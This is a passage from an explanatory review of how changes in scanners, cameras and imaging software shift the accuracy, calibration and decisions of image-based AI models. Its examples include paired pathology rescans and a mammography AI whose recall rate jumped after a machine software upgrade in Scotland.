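How much accuracy fell on unfamiliar scanners depended on the method. Some methods generate a healthy version of each brain scan and compare it with the original to find damage. Most of these outlined the damage significantly less well on unfamiliar scanners when the damaged area was large. All but one of the methods that compare features from a pretrained network mostly kept their accuracy. The size of the damage mattered more than the scanner. Every method did worse on smaller areas of damage, where the gap between familiar and unfamiliar scanners also narrowed, partly because the methods missed much of the damage on both.

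*Impact of Imaging Acquisition and Protocol Variability on Artificial Intelligence Model Performance* (Zhu, Ozkara and colleagues, 2026) also found that the model mattered more than the equipment. The researchers reanalyzed a 2019 competition in which four teams' models read 1,177 head CT scans from five institutions. Accuracy in detecting bleeding and strokes varied with the scanner's manufacturer. Thinner slices were associated with higher accuracy for bleeding and for mass effect (swelling or a growth pushing the brain out of place). The choice of model mattered for every task and consistently had the largest influence, while manufacturer and slice thickness each mattered for only some. A hospital may therefore gain more from choosing a better model than from standardizing its scanners, though the models in this competition are now seven years old.

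### What a "scanner effect" can include

Zhu and colleagues had also planned to examine the effect of the institution, but dropped it because it was too closely tied to the manufacturer, a problem called collinearity. Suppose a model makes errors on 10% of scans at hospital A, which has only GE scanners, and on 18% at hospital B, which has only Siemens scanners. The 8-point difference could come entirely from the scanners, entirely from other differences between the hospitals, or from any mixture of the two, and more scans from the same two hospitals would not separate these effects. The analyst needs a hospital that uses both kinds of scanner on similar patients. Without one, an analyst who includes only the manufacturer in a regression will attribute the full 8 points to the manufacturer.

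Comparisons between public datasets have the same problem. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes four of the large X-ray collections commonly used to test models across hospitals. They come from Boston, Stanford, Maryland and Spain, and the Stanford images start in 2002 and the Boston ones in 2011. Some collections include several views of the chest and others only frontal ones. The researchers used only frontal images taken with the beam passing from back to front, because the view itself is known to reduce accuracy.

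Even when the manufacturer is recorded, it may not be what matters. Elyasi, Dadashi Serej and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Shift in Echocardiography*, trained networks to outline the heart's left ventricle in ultrasound images from several datasets. They scored the results with the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between the network's outline and an expert's, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

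The CAMUS dataset contains only images from GE machines. A network trained on it scored 0.935 on new CAMUS images but only 0.51 to 0.70 on the other five datasets. If the change of manufacturer were the main reason for the drop, the network should have done better on GE images from other datasets than on images from other manufacturers. On the Unity dataset, it scored 0.577 on GE images and 0.606 on Philips images. On another mixed dataset it did better on GE images, 0.705 against 0.604, but that test included only two GE images.

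Within the Unity dataset, a network trained on GE images scored 0.911 on GE images and 0.894 on Philips images. One trained on Philips images scored 0.922 on Philips and 0.893 on GE. Changing manufacturer therefore lowered the score by about 0.02 to 0.03, far less than moving from CAMUS to another dataset did.

Some of the larger losses came from how people had prepared the files. An ultrasound image is fan-shaped, and the datasets framed the fan differently. The researchers blanked out everything outside the fan, cropped each image to it and resized the result without stretching it. This raised the score of a network trained on the HMC-QU dataset and tested on EchoNet-Dynamic from 0.296 to 0.777. Other pairs of datasets gained less, and not every pair improved.

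This study shows that the manufacturer's name may describe the acquisition pipeline poorly, not that the pipeline is unimportant, because cropping and export are also part of it. Two GE machines can produce very different files if their users choose different depth settings, export formats or crops. Elyasi and colleagues treat their analysis of manufacturers as exploratory because only three datasets recorded the manufacturer of each image, and one test group had just 16 GE images.

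A large change of setting can also do little harm. In *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification*, Chandrashekar, Goethert and colleagues (2026) tested a model trained on the Boston X-rays on images from the US Veterans Health Administration. Performance changed little for 13 of the 14 labels, although the hospitals, patients and probably the machines were different. Among the veterans, performance varied more with the year of the exam than with age or sex. The differences between years may partly reflect changes in equipment, but also changes in the patients or in how radiologists write the reports that supply the labels. The researchers did not report results by scanner, so their study can't separate these explanations.

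It is hard to give a typical loss for a change of scanner from these studies. Reported losses range from none to complete failure, and most include an unknown contribution from differences in patients and hospitals, which a paired rescan would remove.

### The same photographs, taken again

Keeping the subject fixed is easier with ordinary photographs. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for training and testing image classifiers, on a screen in a dark room and photographed them repeatedly with a camera. They switched the room lights on and off and varied the sensitivity to light (ISO), shutter speed and size of the lens opening. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 images. Half of the original photographs were for testing, and the researchers photographed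 each of these with 27 manual combinations of settings and with automatic exposure.

| Model | Original photographs | Automatic exposure | Average of manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| SwinV2-B | 92.0% | 60.1% | 65.6% | 89.0% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
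| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

ResNet-50, an older network that many researchers use as a baseline, lost 54 percentage points under automatic exposure. Photographing a screen can't by itself explain this loss, because the network lost only 6 points at the best setting. The two largest models, which had also learned from far more images, lost 10 to 16 points. The average over the manual settings is less informative about normal use, because some combinations made the image so dark or bright that the object was barely recognizable. But most people take pictures with automatic exposure, and accuracy there was lower than the manual average for three of the five models shown.

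Camera makers design automatic exposure to produce images that people like, but those were not always the images that the models classified best. Some of the images that ResNet-50 classified best looked washed out, and it misclassified some that a person could easily recognize.

The screen limits the experiment because it gives off its own light, while most objects only reflect light. A follow-up, *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025), used six lighting conditions instead of two. It also replaced the screen with printed photographs, as *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) explains. Average accuracy over twelve models fell from 90.7% on the originals to 34.2% under automatic exposure. This time the manual settings averaged even less, at 21.4%, but the best one reached 58.3%.

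The researchers also proposed a remedy called Lens. The camera takes the same picture with several settings, and the system keeps the one on which the model is most confident. This raised average accuracy on the printed photographs to 59.8% without retraining. The researchers acknowledge one weakness, which is that a model can be confident and wrong.

*Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* (2026) did not reproduce this advantage when it tested Lens against automatic exposure in a setup modeled on the one with printed photographs. The researchers could not identify a single cause. Possible explanations include the quality of the prints, a different camera and lens, and a mismatch between the area the camera used to set the exposure and the area the classifier saw. If a camera sets its exposure partly for the dark surroundings of a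 picture, the picture may come out too bright. Some of the huge losses under automatic exposure may therefore come from the experimental setup, so they are a poor estimate of the accuracy lost when someone switches cameras in everyday use.

### Phones and processing software

In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) ran the same classification model on nearly identical images from several phone models. The answers differed between phones for 14–17% of the images. Differences in file compression and in the phones' image processing accounted for much of the disagreement.

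Comparing the phones' accuracy would have missed most of this. Suppose each of two phones classifies 80 of 100 photographs correctly. Switching phones may change nothing if both fail on the same 20 photographs, but it changes the answer for 40 if each fails on a different 20. Accuracy stays at 80% in both cases. Similarly, when a hospital replaces a scanner, the model's overall sensitivity might not change even if it now misses different patients.

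Processing can also create the shortcuts described earlier. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) tested this by classifying images according to the most similar training images in an encoder's feature space. In one test, the training images in the correct category had the same processing as the test image, and all the others had different processing. Another test reversed this. Accuracy changed significantly for some encoders and types of processing. Encoders that had learned without labels or captions were the least affected, possibly because their training involved heavy cropping and color changes.

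Using raw sensor data to avoid the camera's software makes the differences between cameras larger, because that software converts each sensor's colors to a common standard. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *RAWild*, trained object detectors on three collections of raw images and then altered the color of the light, the exposure and the number of brightness levels. Accuracy dropped sharply whenever any of these differed from the training conditions.

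Liu and colleagues also compared raw input with standard processing on six sets of test images, using mean average precision, a detection score from 0 to 1. They counted a detection as correct if its box overlapped the true one by at least half. The same basic network scored higher with standard processing on all six sets. The difference was small for ordinary daylight-type exposures (0.896 against 0.866 for raw input) but larger on a set from a 24-bit sensor (0.418 against 0.304). So processing software introduces some differences between cameras and removes others.

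Raw data are still useful for experiments, because a researcher can process one exposure in many ways. *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images* (2022) provides raw microscope and drone images, along with software that reproduces the steps from sensor to picture. Researchers can change one step at a time to isolate its effect on a model while the specimen or landscape stays the same. Such experiments can't cover differences in the lens or sensor, which affect the image before the raw file exists.

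### Wildlife cameras

Camera traps, which photograph passing animals automatically, provide the best-known test of image models on unfamiliar cameras. The task is to name the species or recognize that there is no animal. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes a version of the iWildCam dataset with 129,809 training images from 243 cameras, a test set of new images from the same cameras, and another test set of 42,791 images from 48 other cameras. *WILDS* (2020) reports that a standard model's macro-F1, scored from 0 to 100, fell from 47.0 on the familiar cameras to 31.0 on the new ones.

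This loss on new cameras probably comes more from the change of location than from the camera hardware. Each camera trap stays in one place, so a new camera also means a new background, viewing angle, lighting and mix of animals. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) cites Beery, Van Horn and Perona, who found that models do well on familiar cameras largely because they learn the backgrounds.

Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, tested BioCLIP 2, a newer foundation model that can recognize more than 800,000 species, and gave it a list of the species expected at each of 546 camera traps. Its accuracy, averaged over species, was above 90% at 161 traps but between 50% and 80% at 162 others, so using a large general model had not removed the differences between sites.

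The researchers also followed each camera over time, usually in 30-day intervals. The seasons, plants and animals changed even though the camera stayed in place. When the researchers retrained the model on all earlier images from a site and tested it on the next interval, accuracy often fell. At 20 sites examined closely, the retrained model averaged 53.2% accuracy, compared with 75.8% for the original model. Part of the problem was that the sites had too few images of some species. A better training method raised the average to 82.2%.

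## What changes when the same specimen is scanned on different machines?

A stained slide lasts for years, so a pathology laboratory can scan it on several machines while the tissue, patient and diagnosis stay the same. Only the acquisition pipeline changes in this paired rescan, described earlier. By contrast, moving a wildlife camera also changes the scenery, and comparing hospitals usually means comparing different patients.

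Pairing also makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose a model's scores have a standard deviation of 1 across patients and 0.2 across repeated scans of one slide. A researcher who compares 100 patients scanned on machine A with 100 others scanned on machine B gets a standard error of √(2 × (1² + 0.2²) / 100) ≈ 0.14 for the difference in average scores. If the same 100 slides go through both machines and each machine shifts all scores equally, the differences between patients cancel and the standard error falls to √(2 × 0.2² / 100) ≈ 0.03. The unpaired comparison would need 26 times as many patients per machine to be as precise.

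*SCORPION* (Ryu, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows the benefit on real images. The researchers scanned 48 slides on five scanners and cut out ten matching regions per slide, which gave 480 tissue samples and 2,400 images. When they plotted the color statistics of all the images together, the scanners overlapped so much that they hardly seemed to differ. For each region, they then subtracted the values of a reference scanner, a Leica Aperio AT2, from those of the other scanners. Most of the scanners then separated clearly, except for the color of images from another Leica model, the GT450.

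### 384 breast cancer slides on five scanners

Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, took breast tumor slides from 384 patients at one Stockholm hospital and scanned each slide on five machines: a Grundium Ocus20, a Grundium Ocus40, a Philips Ultra Fast Scanner and two Hamamatsu NanoZoomer-XRs. The two Hamamatsu machines are the same model, so comparing them shows how much results vary when only the individual device changes.

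The researchers tested 13 feature extractors trained on pathology images and one, a ResNet-50, trained on ordinary photographs. Each network turned every small tile of a slide into a list of numbers, and the researchers averaged these lists to get one per slide. All tiles had the same resolution, but the researchers did not correct for color differences between scanners.

They measured how far a slide's features moved between scanners with the cosine distance. For features *u* from one scanner and *v* from another:

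d = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. In a second test, the researchers took a slide's features from one scanner and looked for the closest match among the 384 slides from another. Between the Ocus20 and the Philips scanner, the closest match was the same slide 81.8% of the time with the encoder CONCHv1.5, but only 25.8% with Phikon-v2. Between the two Hamamatsu machines, the match was correct almost every time with every encoder.

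| Test | Most stable | Least stable |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance between scans of the same slide | ResNet-50, CONCH, CONCHv1.5 | UNI, UNI2-h |
| Finding the same slide on another scanner | CONCH, CONCHv1.5 | Phikon-v2 |
| Keeping the distances between patients in proportion | H0-mini | Virchow |
| Keeping the same nearest neighbors on all five scanners | CONCH, CONCHv1.5, H0-mini | Virchow, Virchow2, Phikon-v2 |

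The first row makes ResNet-50 look better than it is. An encoder that gave every slide the same features would have a distance of 0 between scanners and be useless. ResNet-50 gave all slides nearly the same features, and it ranked near the bottom at finding the same slide on another scanner.

The two Hamamatsu machines had the smallest distance of any pair for every encoder, and their images looked the same to the eye. Virchow's features still put the two machines' slides in slightly separate groups. Other encoders might carry fainter traces of the individual device that went undetected, because Thiringer and colleagues did not train a classifier to look for them. Bender and colleagues did train one for photoacoustic scanners.

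Training on more slides did not reliably make encoders less sensitive to the scanner. Virchow2 learned from 3.1 million slides, twice as many as Virchow, and was about as sensitive or more so. CTransPath, a 2022 encoder trained on a little over 30,000 slides, was more stable than several newer ones. The two CONCH models had learned from captioned images, many of which were figures from medical papers. Either the captions or the variety of the figures could explain their stability, and the study can't separate the two.

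The researchers also tested whether these differences would affect a diagnosis. For each encoder, they trained classifiers on breast cancer slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas and tested them on the Stockholm slides. Three tasks were to predict receptors that guide treatment (estrogen, progesterone and HER2), and the other two were to predict the tumor's grade, a measure of how abnormal it looks. They trained each classifier ten times and tested it on images from all five scanners.

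For most classifiers, AUC changed little from scanner to scanner. The clearest exception was tumor grade, where most encoders did worse on images from the Ocus20. The modern encoders were hard to tell apart by AUC, given the margins of error. The encoders with the most stable features were not the most accurate, so a developer choosing by AUC alone would probably not pick one of them.

The classifiers' decisions were less stable. Thiringer and colleagues treated the scanners as five raters judging the same patients and calculated Fleiss' kappa:

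κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if every patient gets the same answer on all five scanners and 0 if agreement is no better than chance. It ranged from about 0.4 for Phikon-v2 on HER2 to 0.85 for CONCHv1.5 on the estrogen receptor. If chance agreement were 50%, two scanners would agree on 70% of patients at the lower value and about 93% at the higher one.

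The predicted probabilities also changed between scanners. The researchers plotted each slide's probability on one scanner against its probability on another. The probabilities were almost equal for the two Hamamatsu machines, but for most other pairs they differed systematically, by an amount that depended on the encoder. With H0-mini, they differed noticeably between a Hamamatsu machine and the Ocus20, although this encoder's features had been among the most stable.

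These plots give indirect evidence about calibration because both scanners imaged the same patients. If the average predicted risk is 20% on one scanner and 30% on the other, at most one of those averages can match the true rate.

### Why the AUC does not reveal the problem

Suppose a model's scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in healthy people, and mean 2.3 and standard deviation 1 in people with cancer. Let H be the score of a random healthy person and C that of a random person with cancer. The difference C − H has mean 2.3 and standard deviation √2, so:

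AUC = P(C > H) = P(C − H > 0) = Φ(2.3 / √2) ≈ 0.95

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If a new scanner adds an amount *b* to every score, as the software update did in the earlier screening example, the AUC stays the same because (C + b) − (H + b) = C − H.

The decision threshold does not move with the scores. If the developer set it at 1.28 on the old scanner, the shares flagged on the new one are:

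healthy people flagged = 1 − Φ(1.28 − b)

people with cancer flagged = 1 − Φ(1.28 − 2.3 − b)

| Change in every score | AUC | Healthy people flagged | People with cancer flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.95 | 2% | 59% |
| None | 0.95 | 10% | 85% |
| +0.8 | 0.95 | 32% | 97% |

An increase of 0.8 would more than triple the share of healthy people flagged. A decrease of 0.8 would make the model miss 41% of cancers instead of 15%, and a clinic would find this harder to notice because there would be fewer false alarms.

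Predicted probabilities change just as much. With these two distributions, each extra point of score multiplies the odds of cancer by e^2.3, or about 10. Adding 0.8 therefore multiplies the predicted odds by e^(2.3 × 0.8) ≈ 6.3. A person whose true risk is 10% has odds of 1 to 9, but the model now predicts odds of 6.3 to 9, a risk of 41%.

Pooling the scanners into one test set would barely reveal the problem. If half the patients are scanned on each machine, regardless of their health, the difference between scanners favors the person with cancer by 0.8 in a quarter of the comparisons between a sick and a healthy person, and favors the healthy person by the same amount in another quarter. The pooled AUC is still about 0.93. To see the shift, a tester has to report sensitivity and specificity at the fixed threshold separately for each scanner.

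A real scanner will not add exactly the same amount to every score. The AUC stays the same under any change that keeps the scores in order, such as stretching the high ones, but it can fall if the scanner affects some slides more than others. Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, found signs in the SCORPION images that the shift depends partly on the slide. When they used other regions to predict how a region's features would differ between scanners, regions from the same slide gave better predictions than unrelated regions from the same scanner.

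### How many patients would get a different answer?

In *Enabling clinical use of foundation models for computational pathology*, Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026) trained models on features from eight pathology encoders to predict whether early colorectal cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. They tested the models on slides from 290 Dutch patients, scanning the slides on both an Aperio AT2 and a NanoZoomer XR. With ordinary training, the predicted class differed between the two scans for 14% to 25% of patients, depending on the encoder.

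The models had been trained on images from both scanners, and most of the training slides had been scanned on both, but the models' answers still weren't consistent between scanners. The task was hard, with average AUCs between 0.63 and 0.72. When a model separates patients this poorly, many may score near the threshold, where a small shift in score changes the answer.

The researchers also predicted survival, using 2,856 patients with six images each. Five were scans of one tissue section on different scanners in Norway. For the sixth, a British laboratory cut a thinner section of the same tumor, stained it and scanned it. Averaged over all 15 pairs of images, 75% to 91% of patients stayed in the same class. Five of those pairs compare different sections as well as different scanners, so this result does not measure the scanner's effect alone.

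High agreement between scanners can also be misleading. Models using the encoder H-optimus-0 kept 90% of patients in the same class, but their balanced accuracy was only 0.55, where guessing gives 0.5. A model can reach high agreement by putting nearly everyone in one class, whichever scanner is used. Henriksen and colleagues also compared the scores directly, using a measure that is 1 when paired scores are identical and 0 when they show no agreement. The measure was only 0.48 for these models.

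Paired slides also show that a classifier can identify the scanner without relying on differences between patients. Such differences might have helped the classifiers in earlier studies that identified hospitals from their images. Henriksen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the scanner from an encoder's features, then tested it on new patients, using largely the same slides for each scanner. It was right 98.6% to 100% of the time, depending on the encoder.

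Ryu and colleagues tested models that outline tissue by measuring how much the outlines from two scans of the same region overlapped. They trained their basic model to mark cancer and the surrounding tissue on images from two of the five SCORPION scanners. The overlap between its outlines, measured by the Dice coefficient, averaged 0.85 over the ten pairs of scanners but was 0.76 for the worst pair. The lowest value matters because a patient's slide might be scanned on those two machines.

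*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* reported more encouraging results for soft tissue tumors. It tested seven models in controlled staining and scanning experiments and found that UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN performed well, especially after training that included a few slides with varied stains. According to Thiringer and colleagues, the study mainly measured accuracy, which can stay the same even when individual answers change, as in the earlier example of the two phones.

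Paired scans can also serve as training material, as *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) proposes.

### Separating the stain from the scanner

An ordinary rescan leaves the stain unchanged, so it can't show the effect of staining. The PLISM dataset, described in *Registered multi-device/staining histology image dataset for domain-agnostic machine learning models*, varies both the stain and the imaging device. Each slide holds samples of 46 human tissues, and the images come from slide scanners and smartphones.

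With PLISM, a researcher can change either the scanner or the stain while keeping the other fixed. Comparing stains is slightly less exact because differently stained slides hold neighboring slices of the tissue, whose cells are similar but not the same. In *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology*, Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) instead simulate staining differences, targeting specific, measurable stain properties, to test a model under controlled conditions.

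### Comparing hospitals with PathoROB

PathoROB tests whether a pathology encoder groups images mainly by tissue or by hospital. The specimens differ from hospital to hospital. In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) applied the test to 20 foundation models, using images of 28 tissue classes from 34 medical centers.

For each image, the robustness index looks at the *k* images with the most similar features, leaving out any from the same slide. It counts two kinds of neighbor. SO neighbors show the same tissue class but come from another hospital. OS neighbors show another class but come from the same hospital. The index adds up these counts over all images:

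robustness index = SO / (SO + OS)

Here is an example with three images and k = 11:

| Image | Same class, other hospital (SO) | Other class, same hospital (OS) | Same class, same hospital | Other class, other hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumor, hospital A | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Normal, hospital B | 3 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Tumor, hospital B | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 |

SO and OS each total 4, so the index is 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.5, which means that tissue class and hospital affect these neighborhoods equally. The index would be 1 if all eight counted neighbors matched only in tissue class, and 0 if they all matched only in hospital. It excludes the last two columns because a neighbor that matches in both respects, or in neither, does not show which one mattered. The third image therefore does not affect the index.

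Images with no neighbor that counts toward the index are common. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) calculated the index for 20 pathology encoders on Camelyon, one of the PathoROB datasets. Only 10% to 46% of the images had any neighbor that counted, depending on the encoder, so each encoder's score came from a different subset of the data. Scores ranged from 0.009 for Phikon to 0.842 for GenBio-PathFM. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) gives a range of 0.463 to 0.877 for the 20 models that Kömen and colleagues tested.

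The index helps predict which encoders encourage shortcuts. Grisi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on data in which hospital and tissue class were increasingly correlated, much as Bender and colleagues had done with two devices. Classifiers built on encoders with a higher index lost less accuracy as the correlation increased. The rank correlation was between 0.86 and 0.92 on the three datasets when the test images came from hospitals in the training data. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that helped develop PathoROB, describes one shortcut failure in which a model confidently classified clearly malignant tissue as normal because it came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue.

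A low index does not show that the scanner is the cause, because hospitals also differ in how they remove, cut and stain tissue, and the index combines all these effects. Replacing the scanners might not help an encoder whose features mostly follow the stain. A high index does not guarantee stability between scanners either. Virchow2 had one of the highest scores on Camelyon, at 0.806, but was among the least stable encoders when Thiringer and colleagues rescanned the same slides. This may partly be because PathoROB checks whether tumor images stay close to one another, while several of the rescanning tests check whether individual patients keep their positions relative to one another.

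### What rescanning leaves out

All of Thiringer's slides came from one hospital, so the study held the patients and the tissue preparation constant. Another hospital with the same scanner may treat different kinds of patients, cut thicker sections, use a paler stain, or clean and focus the machine differently. These differences can add to the scanner's effect or partly cancel it. If a scanner raises every score by 0.8 and the local stain lowers every score by 0.5, scores rise by only 0.3, which a rescan of slides from elsewhere would not predict.

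The share of flagged patients who have cancer also depends on how common cancer is. In the worked example, the AI flags 32% of healthy people and 97% of people with cancer when it uses images from the new scanner. If 10% of patients have cancer, about one in four of those flagged has it. If only 1% do, about one in 33 has it. Rescanning the same slides cannot show how common cancer will be at a new hospital.

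The method is also much harder to use on living patients. A second mammogram exposes the patient to more radiation, and the radiographer has to press the breast flat again, so the tissue lies in a slightly different position.

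## What has happened when finished products met new or updated equipment?

In northeast Scotland, breast screening machines received a software upgrade while researchers were evaluating a commercial AI product. This made it possible to compare thousands of women screened on the same machines before and after the upgrade, which is the next best option when a service can't easily image the same women twice. When the researchers began, they knew of no differences between the machines.

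### A software upgrade in Scotland

The product was Mia 2.0.1, a CE-marked system from the London company Kheiron Medical Technologies. Mia reads the four standard mammograms from a screening visit and assigns each woman a score between 0 and 1. A score at or above the preset threshold of 0.1117 meant that she should come back for further tests. Kheiron had trained and tested Mia on images from four manufacturers' machines, including Hologic's.

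Researchers from the University of Aberdeen and NHS Grampian, the local health service, tested Mia on stored images from 55,916 routine screening visits between April 2016 and March 2019. Radiologists had already read the images and made the decisions, so Mia did not cause any woman to be called back. All the images came from five Hologic Selenia Dimensions machines. Kheiron had calibrated Mia on an older Hologic model, the Lorad Selenia, but nobody had evaluated it on the Selenia Dimensions.

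Mia ranked the women very well, with an AUC of 0.95, but at the preset threshold it would have recalled 47.7% of them, compared with the 5.0% recalled by the screening service. At that threshold, its sensitivity was 97.3% and its specificity was 52.7%.

The researchers gave Kheiron 16,204 screens to choose a threshold for this site, and the company raised the threshold to 0.2938. When the researchers plotted each machine's recall rate by month, they saw it jump on four of the five machines, at a different time on each. Mia had not changed during the study. The researchers checked the software versions in the image headers and found that the jumps coincided with a software upgrade of the mammography machines from version 1.7 to 1.8.

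| Monthly recall rate | Version 1.7 | Version 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, threshold 0.2938 | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
| First human reader | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |

The timing is strong evidence that the upgrade caused the jumps. A change in the women attending would probably not have appeared at each machine in the same month as its new software. The first human reader's specificity also hardly changed, from 95.1% to 95.6%, and sensitivity rose from 85.4% to 87.9%. The upgrade included several enhancements that could have altered the images, and the researchers did not establish which affected Mia.

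The preset threshold was already far too low for this model of machine, and the upgrade then raised the scores further. Only about 18% of the screens came from upgraded machines. Even if Mia had flagged all of those at the preset threshold, it must also have flagged at least 36% of the women imaged with the old software to reach 47.7% overall.

Kheiron next set separate thresholds of 0.2712 for software version 1.7 and 0.4319 for version 1.8. Few women with cancer had been screened with the new software, so the researchers supplied 35 more such cases to make the second threshold depend less on chance. They then tested both thresholds on 45,444 screens that Kheiron had not used to set them.

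| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset threshold | 98.3% | 52.1% | 48.3% |
| Mia, one threshold per software version | 91.4% | 87.6% | 13.0% |
| First human reader | 86.1% | 95.2% | 5.4% |

Changing the thresholds removed 16,033 recalls, but Mia then missed 21 of the 298 cancers it had flagged before. The sensitivities in the table count only cancers that the screening service had found. Mia would also have flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, so some of its extra recalls would have been useful.

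The recall rate of 13.0% was still above the UK limit of 9%. However, that limit applies to the joint decision of two readers and an arbitrator, and Kheiron recommends using Mia alongside a human reader. With the new thresholds, recall rates still ranged from 11.9% to 15.5% across the five machines, more than chance would explain, although all five were the same model.

Collecting as many cancers as Kheiron's set included would take about 16 months in this region, because the set had 200 women with confirmed cancer and screening here found about 150 cancers a year. Some Hologic software versions in the physics department's records were in use for only a year or two. The next section covers methods that align scores automatically, without waiting for diagnoses.

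### The same product in a larger test

Kheiron's product, Mia 2.0, had done well in a much larger evaluation. In *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023) ran it on 275,900 screening cases from 2009 to 2019, from three English centers and one Hungarian center with four sites.

The researchers simulated double reading, in which two people read each mammogram and an arbitrator settles disagreements. Mia took the place of the second reader. When it disagreed with the first reader, the researchers used the arbitrator's original decision if there was one, and otherwise the original second reader's.

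The researchers then compared the results with those of the original human readers. For a measure such as sensitivity, Mia passed if the whole confidence interval for the ratio of the two results lay above 0.9. Double reading with Mia passed this kind of test at every center on every measure, including sensitivity, specificity and recall rate. The researchers estimated that it would have cut the human workload by 30% to 45%, even though the share of cases needing arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3%.

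Mia's own decisions were also consistent across the English centers, with a specificity of 89.2% to 89.9% and a sensitivity of 76.9% to 79.9%. These sensitivities include interval cancers, so they are not comparable with those from Scotland. The Aberdeen researchers cite an early version of this evaluation as the source of their preset threshold. Mia's specificity was about 90% in England but 53% in Scotland, with only a minor difference in version number.

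The evaluation shows that a product can perform similarly on equipment from different manufacturers, but it covered only a few of the configurations that those manufacturers' customers use. Each center supplied images from its main manufacturer: Hologic in Leeds, GE in Nottingham, Siemens in Lincolnshire and IMS Giotto in Hungary. The paper does not name the machine models or software versions. If nobody had evaluated Mia on the Selenia Dimensions before the Scottish study, the Hologic machines in Leeds were presumably a different model.

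When each center uses only one manufacturer's machines, the effect of the equipment also can't be separated from the effects of other differences between centers. Mia had its highest sensitivity (85.7%) and highest specificity (96.1%) in Hungary. Sharma, Ng and colleagues attribute this to regional differences, but the Hungarian center was also the only one with IMS Giotto machines.

Software probably changed at these centers over the ten years, but the researchers combined the years in their main results and also analyzed 2015 separately. Averages like these can hide the effect of an upgrade. If a product recalls 11% of women imaged with the old software and 30% of those imaged with the new, and the new software produces 18% of the images, the overall recall rate is 14.4%, only 3.4 percentage points above the old rate.

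Simulated double reading can also hide a badly placed threshold, because the arbitrator rejects many of the AI's unnecessary recalls. In the Scottish test set, Mia flagged 48.3% of women at the preset threshold and the first human reader flagged 5.4%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 42.9%. If Mia had been the second reader, the final recall rate might have stayed close to normal, but arbitrators would have had to review all of those disagreements. A screening service that expected to arbitrate 12.3% of cases, as in the larger evaluation, would not have had enough staff.

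Many of the researchers in this evaluation worked for Kheiron, although an outside research organization carried out the main statistical analysis. In Scotland, Kheiron staff ran Mia and set the new thresholds without access to the patients' outcomes in the test data, and university researchers measured its performance.

### Training on several manufacturers

Developers have good reason to train products like Mia on several manufacturers' images. In *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers* (2025), Hickman, Gomes and colleagues trained research models to recognize dense breasts, whose high proportion of glandular tissue can hide tumors on a mammogram. One model was trained on Hologic images, another on GE images and a third on equal numbers of Hologic, GE and Siemens images. Each training set had 2,169 women.

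The Hologic model had an AUC of 0.98 on new Hologic images and 0.90 on Siemens images, but only 0.56 on GE images. The GE model had an AUC of 0.97 on GE images, but 0.68 and 0.63 on images from the other two manufacturers. These differences are far too large to be noise from training. When the researchers trained five more Hologic models on other women's images, the AUCs on Hologic images had a standard deviation of 0.003.

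Hologic and Siemens detectors convert X-rays directly into charge and have 70-micrometer pixels, while GE detectors use a phosphor and have 100-micrometer pixels. This could explain why the Hologic model worked on Siemens images but not on GE images. However, the manufacturers also process their images differently, and the researchers could not tell which difference mattered.

The model trained on images from all three manufacturers did best overall, though it was less accurate on GE images than the model trained only on GE images. Women with Siemens images were older on average and had thinner, denser breasts than the other women, which could have affected the results. The labels came from commercial software that estimates density from the images, so an error in that software on one manufacturer's images could also have affected the results.

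This experiment concerned breast density rather than cancer, and the losses are much larger than those of most models that Guo and colleagues tested across manufacturers. Still, it helps explain how Mia could do well on several manufacturers' machines and badly in Scotland. Training on a manufacturer's images prepares an AI model for the configurations in those images, but a different machine or software version from the same manufacturer can still be new to it.

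### An upgrade that improved two models out of three

A software update can also help. In *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning*, Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025) studied shear wave elastography, an ultrasound technique that measures how fast a vibration travels through a breast lump. The vibration travels faster through stiff tissue, and cancers tend to be stiff. The manufacturer had released software that could measure a wider range of speeds, partly to show very stiff lumps better.

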